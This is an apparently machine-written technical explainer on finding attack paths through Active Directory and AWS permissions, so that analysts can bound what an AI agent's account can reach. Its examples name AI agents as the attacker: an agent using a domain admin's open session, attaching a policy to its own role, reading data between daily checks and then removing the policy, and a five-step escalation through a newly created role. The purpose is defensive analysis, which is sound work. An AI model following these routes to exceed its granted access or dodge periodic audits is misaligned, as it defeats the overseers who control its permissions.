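1. Mark the starting principals as reached.
2. Take the node at the front of the queue and look at every traversable edge that leaves it.
3. When an edge leads to an unmarked node, mark that node, note which node it was reached from, and add it to the back of the queue.
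4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the target has a mark or the queue is empty.

The search handles every node one step away before any node two steps away, and so on, so it first reaches each node by a path with the fewest possible edges. Following the notes back from the target gives that path. If the queue empties, the marked nodes are everything the agent can reach.

A search of the Heat-ray graph that crosses each edge at most once takes no more than about 4.5 million steps, which is little work for a modern computer.

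Listing every path can be impractical because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of accounts. If a graph has 20 layers of two accounts each, and both accounts in one layer control both accounts in the next, it has 40 accounts but 2²⁰, or more than a million, paths from the first layer to the last. Robbins and colleagues show a count of 20,346,385 shortest attack paths in their slides and advise against trying to analyse all paths. To bound an agent's authority, an analyst needs to know only whether a path exists.

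The shortest path isn't necessarily the easiest one. Robbins describes a route to Domain Admins, found in a real organisation's data, that required the attacker to reset an active user's password. The user would probably notice when the old password stopped working. A longer route might avoid that, but breadth-first search counts only edges, not how likely each step is to be noticed.

### Four edges from an agent to Domain Admins

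Suppose a company runs an agent that sorts support tickets. Its account, ticket-agent, belongs to a group called Support Tools, which administers two servers. Lee, a domain administrator, has logged on to one of them to install an update and left the session open:

ticket-agent → *MemberOf* → Support Tools → *AdminTo* → SERVER-1 → *HasSession* → lee-admin → *MemberOf* → Domain Admins

The search proceeds in rounds:

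| Edges from the agent | Nodes the search reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | ticket-agent |
| 1 | Support Tools |
| 2 | SERVER-1 and SERVER-2 |
| 3 | lee-admin |
| 4 | Domain Admins |

The agent has direct authority to administer the two servers. An access review would find this and might well approve it, because a support agent could have good reason to manage support servers. The agent needs to do something new only at the third edge, where it uses Lee's credentials. A reviewer could not find the connection in the settings of ticket-agent, Support Tools or Domain Admins, because it comes from where Lee happened to log on.

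Now suppose Lee logs off. When SharpHound next collects data, the *HasSession* edge has gone, and BloodHound reports no path to Domain Admins.

Some risk remains after Lee logs off, because Lee is still a domain administrator and ticket-agent still administers the server. Lee may log on again for the next update, and the agent can wait until then. If the agent had already copied Lee's credentials, it would still have them.

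The answer also depends on which logins the analyst turns into edges:

| Logins that become edges | Result after Lee logs off |
|---|---|
| Sessions open when the collector runs | No path |
| Any login in the past week | Path through Lee |
| Any login that the server's settings allow | Path through Lee and every other domain administrator who may log on there |

Heat-ray used roughly the second rule, discarding the time of each login and treating the account as available on that computer from then on. That covers routine behaviour but would miss an administrator who logs on twice a year. Ngo distinguishes connections that an administrator uses regularly from those used only when needed, and criticises defence models that assume a static graph. For an upper bound on the agent's authority, the third rule is the right one, even though some of the paths it produces will never be usable.

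An analyst who has only BloodHound's data can approximate Heat-ray's rule over a longer period by combining several collections and keeping each *HasSession* edge for some months after BloodHound last detected it. According to SpecterOps, every edge includes the time of its last detection.

### Choosing the target

Domain Admins is the obvious target, but an attacker can also gain control of the domain by other routes. BloodHound calls the most critical objects *Tier Zero*, typically the domain controllers and other core infrastructure. The name comes from Microsoft's older tier model, which puts the systems that control the directory in tier 0, business servers in tier 1, and ordinary users and workstations below them. Administrators of a tier may manage it and the tiers below, but they aren't supposed to log on to a lower-tier computer with their privileged accounts. Lee's login broke that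 rule if the ticket server was in tier 1.

A search for attack paths to Tier Zero can miss serious ones if an object that belongs in Tier Zero was left out. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) gives an example. Some versions of VMware's ESXi, software that runs virtual machines, automatically gave administrator rights to any domain group named "ESX Admins", whatever its purpose. Companies often run their domain controllers as virtual machines on ESXi, and an ESXi administrator could copy the directory's database from one. The group therefore belonged in Tier Zero, although its name doesn't suggest it. SpecterOps found attack paths to it from groups as broad as Authenticated Users. An analyst whose only target was Domain Admins could have missed them. VMware has fixed the behaviour in version 8.0 but offers only a workaround for 7.0.

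A search can also start from Tier Zero and follow the arrows in reverse, finding every principal with a path to it in a single pass. SpecterOps calls the number of these principals the *exposure count*, and their share of all principals in the directory the *exposure percentage*. These figures are useful for comparing one month with the next. For a particular agent, the analyst only needs to know whether its accounts are among the principals found.

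### How common such paths are

Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen say in *ADSynth* that the graph of a medium-sized company's directory can have millions of nodes. Robbins and colleagues built BloodHound after working with an organisation that had hundreds of thousands of computers and hundreds of domains, where analysing one domain by hand took weeks. BloodHound found a path there that crossed seven domains and ended in control of the organisation's root domain.

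The most often quoted figures on how many users have a path come from SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial edition of BloodHound. In the sponsored article *From Access to Attack Paths*, Atkinson (2025), the company's chief technology officer, claims that every BloodHound Enterprise deployment to date had at least one unprivileged identity with a path to critical resources, and that on average 70% of unprivileged users had a path to a high-value target.

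The first claim is easy to believe, since it takes only one path among thousands of accounts. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the article doesn't give the number of organisations or the spread between them, and the sample consists of companies that bought a product for finding these paths. Atkinson also says that an attacker who phishes a random user has a seven in ten chance of fully compromising the company. That doesn't follow, because the article's high-value targets include business-critical systems as well as domain administrators, some paths will fail in practice, and an attacker may not manage to follow the rest.

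The number has nevertheless started to circulate as an independent fact. Ngo cites Atkinson for the claim that about 70% of users in "surveyed networks" have a path to Tier Zero. This wording is narrower than the original claim and sounds more like a study result.

Large percentages are possible because one setting can expose everyone. SpecterOps reports finding companies where Domain Users, the group that normally contains every user account, had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years. If one domain administrator logs on to one of those workstations, every user has a path. A company that removes the setting could go from nearly 100% to a small figure overnight, so the average of 70% may describe few companies. The Heat-ray paper also reports computers that gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. In the graph, ten rounds of changes to such settings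 cut the number of sampled computers that could reach over 1,000 others from 981 to 41.

Based on these figures, ordinary domain accounts have a path to something important often enough that a company should run the search before assuming an agent's account has none.

### What synthetic graphs reproduce

Independent evidence is scarce partly because a directory graph shows how to attack the organisation it describes. Dunagan and colleagues said they analysed only one organisation for this reason. Researchers therefore often work with artificial graphs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, two common generators, DBCreator and ADSimulator, assign permissions at random and do not account for the tier model, and it is difficult to produce a network of 100,000 nodes with ADSimulator.

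Their own generator, ADSynth, starts from published guidance on how to organise a directory, and builds a graph in three stages:

1. It creates departments, locations, tiers, groups, users and computers.
2. It adds permissions and logins that respect the tiers. Administrators receive control over resources in their own tier or below, and users log on only where the model permits.
3. It adds mistakes, such as a powerful account with a session on a lower-tier computer, or an ordinary user with rights over a privileged one.

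ADSynth represents permissions as links between sets, because administrators usually give a group rights over a whole organisational unit. If 200 support staff may manage 3,000 computers, one link between the two sets stands for 600,000 individual permissions. The researchers compared ADSynth's graphs with those from the other generators and with a real university's directory, and used the graphs to show the limits of a published defence algorithm.

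The directory structure ADSynth generates is more realistic than random permissions, but the mistakes in it are still assumed. The person running the program chooses how many misconfigured logins and permissions to add, and the program picks the accounts and computers at random. The share of users with a path to Tier Zero therefore depends heavily on that choice and isn't evidence about real companies. Real mistakes also cluster, as in the Heat-ray data, where a few scripts that logged on to many computers with highly privileged accounts caused much of the exposure.

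Synthetic graphs are better suited to testing a search program. The analyst can plant a path from an agent's account to Tier Zero and check that the program finds it. This is hard to do with real data because nobody has a complete list of the paths. The test doesn't cover the collector, which on a real network has to gather data from thousands of computers, some of which don't respond.

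## Checking which single cloud requests a set of policies allows

In Active Directory, one access-control entry often becomes one edge. Cloud permissions take more work because several policies can apply to the same request, so the analyst has to work out what they allow together before drawing an edge such as "the agent's role may read this file". A *single-request check* does this by finding which individual requests would succeed under the current policies. Amazon has built several tools that run these checks for AWS with a logic solver.

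### What a policy statement contains

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an *effect*, either allow or deny, and describes the requests it applies to:

- the *principal* making the request, such as a user, a role or a whole account
- the *action*, such as s3:GetObject, which reads a file from Amazon's S3 storage service
- the *resource*, such as a file or a *bucket* (S3's name for a container of files)
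- optionally a *condition*, such as the network that the request must come from

A policy attached to a user or role leaves out the principal because it always applies to that identity. Names can contain wildcards. An asterisk matches any number of characters, and a question mark matches exactly one.

Suppose a company's reporting agent uses a role called report-agent. One statement in the role's policy allows it to read reports/*, meaning every file in the bucket "reports". Another denies it access to reports/payroll/*. The agent can read reports/sales.csv but not reports/payroll/may.csv, whichever statement comes first. It can't read invoices/may.csv either, because no statement allows that.

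### The order in which AWS checks policies

Most requests involve more than one policy. AWS (2025) gives this order:

| Step | What AWS looks at | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every policy that applies to the request | A single matching deny ends in refusal |
| 2 | Resource control policies, an organisation's caps on access to its resources | AWS refuses the request unless they allow it |
| 3 | Service control policies, an organisation's caps on its users and roles | AWS refuses the request unless they allow it |
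| 4 | The resource-based policy, which sits on the resource itself | Within one account, an allow here can be enough |
| 5 | Identity-based policies, which sit on the user, group or role | AWS refuses the request if neither these nor the resource's policy allow it |
| 6 | The permissions boundary, a cap on one user or role | AWS usually refuses the request unless the boundary allows it |
| 7 | The session policy, a cap on one set of temporary credentials | AWS usually refuses the request unless the policy allows it |

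Only the policies in steps 4 and 5 can grant permissions, and the others can only remove them. When the role and the resource belong to the same account, a grant from either side is normally enough, but when they belong to different accounts, both sides must grant access. Each role also has a *trust policy* listing who may switch into it, and this policy must explicitly allow the switch even within one account.

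The word "usually" in the last two rows allows for exceptions. Suppose the company gives report-agent a permissions boundary that covers only the reports bucket, and a payroll bucket in the same account has a policy that grants access to report-agent. The boundary still blocks the agent if that policy names the role, but not if it names one particular *session* of the role (a single period of use with its own identifier). In the second case the agent can read the payroll files, and an analyst who treated the boundary as a hard limit would miss that access.

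### Turning a policy into a formula

Amazon's Zelkova, which dates from 2018, checks a single policy by translating it into logic. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe the translation in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. A request becomes three variables: the principal *p*, the action *a* and the resource *r*. Conditions add further variables, for example for the network address. The policy becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows:

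allowed(*p*, *a*, *r*) = (some allow statement matches) ∧ ¬(some deny statement matches)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". For the policy on report-agent, this gives:

(*a* = s3:GetObject ∧ *r* matches reports/\*) ∧ ¬(*a* = s3:GetObject ∧ *r* matches reports/payroll/\*)

Zelkova passes the formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a formula true. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are rules about strings, numbers and similar data.) To check whether the policy lets the agent read payroll files, the analyst adds "*a* = s3:GetObject ∧ *r* matches reports/payroll/\*". This contradicts the second half of the formula, so the solver finds that no values make the combined formula true.

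The same method can compare two policies. Policy *P* is no more permissive than policy *Q* if no request satisfies

*P* ∧ ¬*Q*

That is, *P* allows nothing that *Q* refuses. Backes and colleagues use a university course as their example. Under the first policy, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. Under the second, everyone may read everything in the course's bucket, except that students may not read the answers.

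The second policy is more permissive than the first. It allows everything the first does, and it also lets students read the class roster and strangers read the answers. Its author probably thought only about the students.

An analyst can also test a security rule by writing it as a policy and comparing real policies with it. Suppose the university wants people to read files only from its own network. The analyst writes a policy *Q* that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. A real policy *P* breaks the rule exactly when *P* ∧ ¬*Q* has a solution, and any solution is a request to read files from outside the network. The same technique can prove that an agent's permissions stay within a set limit.

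Zelkova can also return "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something the tool can't handle. An analyst who wants an upper bound has to count "unknown" as a possible yes.

### Why sample requests are not enough

An alternative is to try some requests and see which succeed, but there are too many to try them all. A 12-digit AWS account number and a 128-bit IPv6 address alone have more than 10⁵⁰ possible combinations.

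A tester can still choose requests that seem likely to matter, but the important one may be hard to think of. Backes and colleagues give an example from Amazon's message-queue service, where a policy lets anyone send a message to a queue if the message's source is the topic "mytopic". With the ordinary comparison operator, only messages from mytopic get through. The ForAllValues operator looks like a small variation, but it accepts a request if *every* source the request lists is mytopic. A request that lists no source also passes, because it has no source that breaks the rule.

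Anyone in the world could write to the queue by leaving the field out. A tester who sent one message from mytopic and one from another topic would see the first succeed and the second fail, and would probably conclude that the policy worked. Zelkova finds the flaw because its formula has a separate variable for whether the field exists, and the solver checks both cases.

Searching the policy's text for dangerous patterns isn't reliable either. A search for wildcards would flag both versions of the queue policy because both allow every principal, although only one is open to the public.

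### How hard the problem is

Backes and colleagues state that wildcards make the problem *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every case.

The pattern \*a??? shows where the difficulty comes from. It matches any string whose fourth-to-last character is "a". A program reading the string from left to right can't detect the end in advance, so it has to keep track of which of the last four characters it read were an "a", and there are 16 possibilities. With 20 question marks instead of three, there are 2²¹, or about two million. A program comparing such patterns can check these possibilities one at a time, which saves memory but may take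 very long.

Real policies are rarely this awkward. In a random sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. One solver is Amazon's own extension of Z3, a widely used solver, which turns patterns into the kind of string-reading machine described above. In a million cases where a matching request existed, this extension was fastest only 525 times, but the other solvers often never finished those cases. For instance, neither Z3 nor another solver, CVC4, could determine whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. No string does, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can absorb the extra "b".

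The experience of Stedi, which stores and processes customer data on AWS, suggests that the hard cases need this effort. Stedi wrote its own checker with Z3. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) report in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* that the checker took a median of 58 milliseconds on 1,000 randomly generated policies. The slowest took 12.6 seconds, and run times varied more as the number of wildcards grew.

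### When each policy alone gives the wrong answer

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but AWS combines policies to decide whether to allow a request. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) show in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* why analysing the policies separately and then combining the results doesn't work.

In the example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a file from a bucket called Photo in account 222. The two relevant policies are Ace's identity-based policy and Photo's resource-based policy. In two of the three cases, Photo's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole, without mentioning Ace.

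| Case | Photo's policy | Ace's policy | Does Photo's policy alone allow Ace? | Does Ace's policy alone allow it? | What AWS decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grants access to account 111 | None | No | No | Refuses |
| B | None | Allows reading Photo | No | Yes | Refuses |
| C | Grants access to account 111 | Allows reading Photo | No | Yes | Allows |

In case A, the owner of Photo has trusted account 111, but nobody in account 111 has passed that access on to Ace. In case B, account 111 has given Ace a permission that the owner of Photo never agreed to. In case C, the owner of Photo has trusted account 111 and account 111 has given Ace the permission, so the request succeeds.

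Checking each policy separately gives "no" and "yes" in both B and C, but AWS refuses the request in B and allows it in C. No rule for combining the two answers can therefore be right in both cases. Requiring "yes" for both policies gives a false negative in C, and accepting "yes" for either gives a false positive in B.

The separate analysis goes wrong because it asks only whether Photo's policy allows *Ace*. It also has to ask whether Photo's policy allows *account 111*, which can then delegate the access. Leaving aside explicit denials, the correct rule for this example is:

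Ace's policy allows Ace ∧ (Photo's policy allows Ace ∨ Photo's policy allows account 111)

The symbol ∨ means "or". In case C, the first and last parts are true. In case B, Photo has no policy, so both parts in the brackets are false.

Amazon's newer tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, applies rules like this one to every type of policy. It describes the order of AWS's decisions in a small special-purpose language and calls Zelkova to work out what a single policy allows. In the example, it calls Zelkova on Photo's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. It then joins the resulting formulas into one for the solver.

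In Case C, the owner of Photo can't tell from reviewing the bucket's policy which roles in account 111 can read it, because the administrators of account 111 decide that. If one of those roles belongs to an AI agent, the agent's name appears nowhere in account 222.

### Testing the model against the real system

Barnett and colleagues compared their model, the program that AWS runs, and a second program that they wrote from AWS's public documentation. They generated about 1,500 tests, which covered the combinations of policy types and of whether each policy allowed the request, explicitly denied it, or did not mention it.

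The model and the real program agreed on every test. The program based on the documentation differed from them in two unusual situations, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One situation involved NotPrincipal, an element that applies a statement to everybody except the principals it lists. The documentation hadn't fully explained how NotPrincipal works with permissions boundaries, and AWS now warns customers not to use it to deny access to roles or users that have a boundary. An analysis tool built from the documentation alone would probably have differed in the same two situations.

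The agreement is good evidence, but the tests cover how AWS combines policies, not every way of writing one. If Zelkova handled an unusual condition incorrectly, these tests could miss it. Barnett and colleagues rely on Zelkova's years of use and testing for that part. They work for AWS, which keeps the real program's code private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison in full.

The combined check is fast enough to run routinely. In a random sample of a million requests from services inside Amazon, the median response took 182 milliseconds and 99% took no more than 349 milliseconds. One of those services regularly checks which principals can reach Amazon's most sensitive customer data. Another checks changes to organisation-wide caps before anyone applies them, to make sure the changes don't open new access or block something a team needs.

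### Asking who has access

A comparison requires someone to decide in advance what the policy should allow. Many administrators don't know how to write that down, or would forget something. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, launched in 2019, instead returns a short list of who has access, for a person to review. It uses *stratified abstraction*, a method Backes, Berrueco and colleagues describe in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*.

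Their example is a policy with three statements:

1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organisation 2.
3. Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

Listing every allowed request would be hopeless, but the policy treats most requests alike. It mentions only two networks and two organisations, so it can't tell any other network from the rest, or any other organisation. That leaves nine kinds of request:

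| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Network B** | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| **Any other network** | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

The description "anyone on network A" covers three of the five allowed kinds of request, so one entry can replace three. The algorithm finds such descriptions by starting with the broadest one. For each description, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request that fits this description but none of the narrower ones below it. If so, the algorithm keeps the description. Otherwise, it tries the narrower ones.

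It starts with "any request". Zelkova looks for an allowed request from some other network and some other organisation, and there is none, so the algorithm splits the description into four: network A, network B, organisation 1 and organisation 2. "Network A" passes, because the policy allows requests from there by other organisations. "Organisation 2" passes as well. "Network B" and "organisation 1" fail, so the algorithm tries the two together, and that passes. After six questions it has three findings:

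- Requests from network A have access.
- Requests from organisation 2 have access.
- Requests from network B have access if they come from organisation 1.

The second finding is slightly too broad, because the policy refuses requests from organisation 2 when it uses network B. This imprecision keeps the list of findings short. The findings are an over-approximation that covers every request the policy allows, so a reviewer who accepts every finding can accept the whole policy.

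Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies in a random sample of policies in use. For 64% of them, the method produced at most a fifth of the possible findings. Each finding took under 430 milliseconds, except for one policy, where each took about 2.3 seconds.

### What Access Analyzer covers today

The original version looked only for access from outside the accounts a customer trusts, which AWS calls the *zone of trust*. The zone can be one account or a whole organisation, and an *external* finding reports a resource that somebody outside it can use. These findings wouldn't help with an agent inside the company, because the tool treats any sharing within the zone as safe, as AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains.

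In June 2025, AWS added *internal* findings, which report the customer's own users and roles that can access a resource the customer has selected. The service now also offers *custom policy checks*, which developers can run before they put a policy into use. The main functions differ in how many policies they read:

| Function | What it reads | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| External findings | The resource's own policy, plus resource control policies | Who outside the zone of trust can use this resource? |
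| Internal findings | Identity-based and resource-based policies, both kinds of organisation-wide cap, and permissions boundaries | Which of our users and roles can use this resource? |
| Check for new access | Two versions of one policy | Does the new version allow anything that the old one didn't? |
| Check that access isn't granted | One policy | Does this policy allow any of the access that we have listed? |
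| Check for public access | One resource-based policy | Could anybody in the world use this resource? |

Internal findings come closest to showing an agent's direct authority in AWS, but AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* lists only six types of resource that they support: two types of S3 bucket, DynamoDB database tables and streams, and two types of database snapshot. They don't cover encryption keys, stored secrets or roles. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the feature also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

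AWS says that internal findings reveal "complex access paths", meaning that a principal gains access through a combination of identity-based and resource-based policies, as Ace does in case C. A reader who knows attack graphs might take the phrase to include one role switching into another, but the documentation describes no such step. Suppose report-agent can't read a customer database but is allowed to switch into a role called export, which can read it. On AWS's description, the findings for the database would list export but not report-agent. The analyst would then need to know who can switch into export, and can't learn that from internal findings because they don't support roles as resources.

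SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) describes how BloodHound Enterprise tries to connect policy evaluation with path search. The July 2026 release evaluates AWS's policy types together, then draws the results as arrows that a search can follow.

Stedi wanted to show that its employees could never reach customers' data, even by switching from role to role. Any chain of roles that reaches the data must end in a role that can read it directly. Jeon and colleagues can therefore list the roles in the customer's account that have this access and look for any that shouldn't, without searching the chains. This works as long as nobody unexpected can get into the roles that should have access.

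AWS has also developed Cedar, a policy language companies can use for permissions inside their own applications. Its designers left out loops and regular expressions, partly to make policies easier to analyse. Cedar's analyser, like Zelkova, turns policies into formulas for a solver, and it can check, for instance, that a rewritten set of policies allows exactly the same requests as the old one. It considers every possible state of the application's data, such as which users belong to which group. If it finds that no one outside the finance group can open a payroll record, this stays true whoever joins or leaves the group, but the analyser doesn't check whether an agent could add itself to the group.

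### Whether formal guarantees are worth the trouble

In the conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, Kaushik (2022) questioned how much this mathematics adds. Kaushik, then an undergraduate researcher at UCLA who had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that formal guarantees were "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik also pointed out that a check is only as good as the rule it is given, and that broad rules are hard to express as a comparison between two policies, but still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, with modest expectations.

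Some later evidence supports the first point. Before IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer existed, the Amazon team that monitors sensitive data combined policies in its own improvised way and sent the result to Zelkova. Barnett and colleagues reran 3,819 of the team's requests with the new tool and got the same answer every time. The team had still used a solver, but its rules for combining policies had worked without a full formal model. Stedi's checker found a role that Jeon and colleagues hadn't expected, which could read any file in S3, though a simple script that searched for wildcards would probably have found it too.

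A list of known bad patterns may be enough for a security team that wants to catch common mistakes. An analyst who wants to claim that an agent *cannot* read the payroll files needs the guarantee, because a pattern search that finds nothing shows only that no known pattern matched. In both the queue policy and case C, a sensible-looking shortcut gives the answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes". The full check usually takes less than a second, so there is little reason to accept that risk.

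Stratified abstraction only partly answers the point about rules. Nobody has to write a rule before seeing the findings, but a person still has to judge each one. A rule can also be correct and still leave out something important. For example, "The agent must not be able to read the payroll files" is easy to write and check, but it doesn't cover the requests that could make it false later.

### Requests that change the policies

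Suppose Ace is an AI agent's role in case A, where Photo's policy grants access to account 111 but Ace has no policy that lets it read Photo. The agent sets up roles for new projects, so it may attach policies to any role in account 111, and nobody thought to exclude Ace.

The analyst uses the solver to check whether Ace can read Photo, and it correctly returns no. If the agent then attaches a policy to its own role that allows it to read Photo, case A turns into case C and AWS allows the next request, even though nothing in account 222 has changed.

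The solver's formula describes the policies at one moment, and a request that attaches a policy changes them, so the next check needs a new formula. The analyst could also have asked whether Ace may attach policies to roles, and the answer would have been yes. One of AWS's custom checks can look for this kind of permission in a single policy. But each of these answers concerns one request. To check a sequence of two, the analyst has to work out what the policies would be after the first request and then ask about the second.

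Regular checks can still miss access that is granted and removed between them. AWS analyses the policies for internal findings once a day. Even if both accounts belonged to one organisation that used the feature, the agent could attach the policy in the morning, copy the photos and remove the policy by lunchtime. The analyses before and after would both correctly find that Ace had no access.

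## Following cloud permissions through several steps

Ace gained access to the photos by attaching a policy to its own role. Forbidding Ace from editing its own role may not be enough, because a role that can edit other roles may be able to reach the photos through one of them. To find such routes, the analyst has to list the requests that change what a principal can do and then work out what a series of them could achieve.

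### Requests that change authority

Most AWS requests leave everyone's permissions as they were. Those that change what a principal can do mostly fall into four kinds:

| Kind of request | Example | What the principal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on a role | report-agent switches into export | Everything export may do |
| Editing a policy or a group | An agent attaches a broader policy to a role it uses | Whatever the new policy allows |
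| Changing code that runs under another identity | An agent edits a program that runs as billing | Everything billing may do |
| Issuing a credential | An agent creates an access key for a colleague's account | Everything the colleague may do |

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a small example. User A can switch into role B. Role B can create an access key for user C and start a virtual machine that runs as role D. User A can therefore gain all the permissions of C and D, even if A's own policy mentions neither.

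Some of these steps need several permissions together. *Privilege Escalation*, part of the documentation for the policy scanner Cloudsplaining, lists combinations that let a principal gain more access than its owner intended. In one entry, a user who may create a function in Lambda, the AWS service that runs small programs called functions, assign an existing role to it and run it can do anything that role can do. Without the right to assign a role, the other two permissions don't give this access.

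TAC, a research program whose current version dates from 2026, searches AWS configurations for such escalations. It sorts them into five categories, including code execution, credential takeover and permission delegation. In all five, one entity's permissions spread to another, which is called a *permission flow* in TAC's terminology.

The permissions a step needs may also be spread over several of an agent's credentials. Suppose one of its accounts can edit a function but not run it, and another can run the function but not edit it. Neither account can misuse the function's role alone, but an agent with both can. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025), in *SkyEye*, criticize tools that examine one credential at a time for missing such combinations.

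### A role that cannot edit itself

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) starts with an account that has one role and one bucket. The role, dept2/Admin, may create and manage any role whose name starts with "dept2/". As a precaution, its policy denies it those actions on itself. The bucket, "classified", lets roles whose names start with "dept1/" read its files and explicitly denies everyone else.

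Every single-request check gives a reassuring answer. The role dept2/Admin can't read the files, can't change its own permissions and can't touch the bucket's policy. Yet somebody who controls it can read the files in five steps (the name "helper" is added here):

| Step | Request | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dept2/Admin creates a role called dept2/helper | The new role has no permissions |
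| 2 | dept2/Admin gives dept2/helper a policy that allows every S3 action | The bucket's denial still stops the new role from reading |
| 3 | dept2/Admin switches into dept2/helper | The attacker can now make requests as either role |
| 4 | dept2/helper deletes the bucket's policy | The denial is gone |
| 5 | dept2/helper reads the files | The attacker has the data |

After step 4 the bucket has no policy, and the role and the bucket are in the same account, so the permission from step 2 is enough. The precaution fails because it protects only one named role, and dept2/Admin can create others.

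In a shorter test scenario from Shevrin and Margalit, one role may create roles with any name, and the bucket trusts every role whose name starts with a certain prefix. An attacker using the first role creates a role with that prefix, switches into it and reads the files, without editing any policy. A company that lets an agent create roles for new projects should therefore check which other policies trust roles by name.

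### Searching for sequences with a solver

Shevrin and Margalit find such chains by *model checking*, which explores the states a system can reach and looks for a forbidden one. Here a state records which roles exist, what has happened to each policy, and which principals' credentials the attacker holds. Let *I*(*s*) be true for the starting state, *T*(*s*, *s*′) be true if one allowed request turns state *s* into state *s*′, and *G*(*s*) be true if the attacker can read the target in state *s*. A chain with *n* changes exists if the following formula has a solution:

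*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ) ∧ *G*(*s*ₙ)

In *bounded model checking*, a program tries *n* = 0, 1, 2, and so on up to a limit. For the classified bucket, the formula first has a solution at *n* = 4. That solution gives the first four requests, and the fifth reads the files.

This works only if the number of states is finite, but an attacker could write endlessly many different policies. Shevrin and Margalit deal with this by assuming that an attacker who can edit a policy always writes the most permissive one. Each policy then has only three possible conditions: original, updated or deleted. Two Boolean (true-or-false) variables record them, and the rules are:

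- A policy allows a request if ¬deleted ∧ (updated ∨ one of its original allow statements matches).
- A policy denies a request if ¬deleted ∧ ¬updated ∧ one of its original deny statements matches.

Role names need a similar reduction. The policies in the example distinguish names only by whether they match dept1/\*, dept2/\* or dept2/Admin, so three Boolean variables are enough to describe any name. The program treats dept1/Alice and dept1/Bob as interchangeable, and it rules out impossible combinations, such as a name that starts with both prefixes. A *SAT solver*, which is simpler than an SMT solver and handles only Boolean variables, then does the main search.

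The model has a fixed number of empty slots for newly created roles. The proof by Harrison and colleagues that no general method exists relied on commands that could keep creating subjects. Fixing the number of slots avoids that problem, but the search can't find a chain that needs more new roles than there are slots.

If the search finds nothing up to its limit, a longer chain may still exist. A shortest chain never visits the same state twice, so the program could rule out longer chains by trying as many steps as there are states, but in practice there are far too many states. Three hundred policies with three possible conditions each have 3³⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10¹⁴³.

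A technique called *k-induction* can sometimes show much sooner that the target is unreachable. The solver tries to prove that whenever the target has stayed out of reach for *k* steps in a row, it stays out of reach at the next step. If the proof succeeds and the search has found no path within the first *k* steps from the real starting state, no chain of any length reaches the target. Shevrin and Margalit explain this technique but left it out of their program to focus on finding attacks, so the program can find a path but can't prove that none exists.

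### Permissions can fall as well as rise

Researchers call a model *monotonic* if no step an attacker takes rules out another step. BloodHound's graph searches are monotonic because a node stays reached once the search has marked it. Shevrin and Margalit couldn't assume this for AWS, where attaching a policy can add a denial as well as a permission.

Suppose an agent tries to read an encrypted payroll file. AWS allows the request only if the agent's role has permission both to read the file and to use its encryption key. The role already has permission to use the key. The agent can also attach an existing policy to the role that allows reading the file but denies use of the key, so the role never has both permissions at once. A monotonic search would keep the key permission when it adds the read permission, and would wrongly report that the agent can read the file.

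Removing a policy from a role can also expand the role's access. Suppose the agent's role has a policy called "contractor", which lets it read the company wiki and explicitly denies it the payroll files, while a second policy allows it to read every file. If the agent can detach "contractor", it can give up access to the wiki and gain access to the payroll files. A search that treats the original denials as permanent would miss this path.

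Assuming that permissions never disappear can therefore create false positives, while assuming that denials never disappear can create false negatives. An analyst who wants an upper bound can safely make only the first assumption. The simplest cautious approach is to ignore every denial, or at least every denial that somebody on a possible path could remove. If the target is still unreachable, no order of requests can reach it. If the cautious search finds a path, an order-sensitive search such as Shevrin and Margalit's can check whether it works.

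Shevrin and Margalit make similar choices about conditions. If their program doesn't recognise a condition, it assumes that an allow statement applies and that a deny statement doesn't. It also ignores firewalls and assumes that stolen credentials don't expire during the attack. These assumptions all favour the attacker. The program is less cautious about actions, because it skips any that they haven't modelled. They describe the model as neither complete nor sound, meaning that it can miss real attacks and report impossible ones.

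### What the search found in real accounts

Shevrin and Margalit tested speed on data from nearly 100 AWS accounts at a large financial institution, to which they added chains of one to five steps. On a laptop, the Boolean version found every chain within a single account in under 40 seconds. These accounts had 200 to 700 users, roles, policies and similar objects. A version that kept role names as text exceeded the 20-minute limit on every five-step chain.

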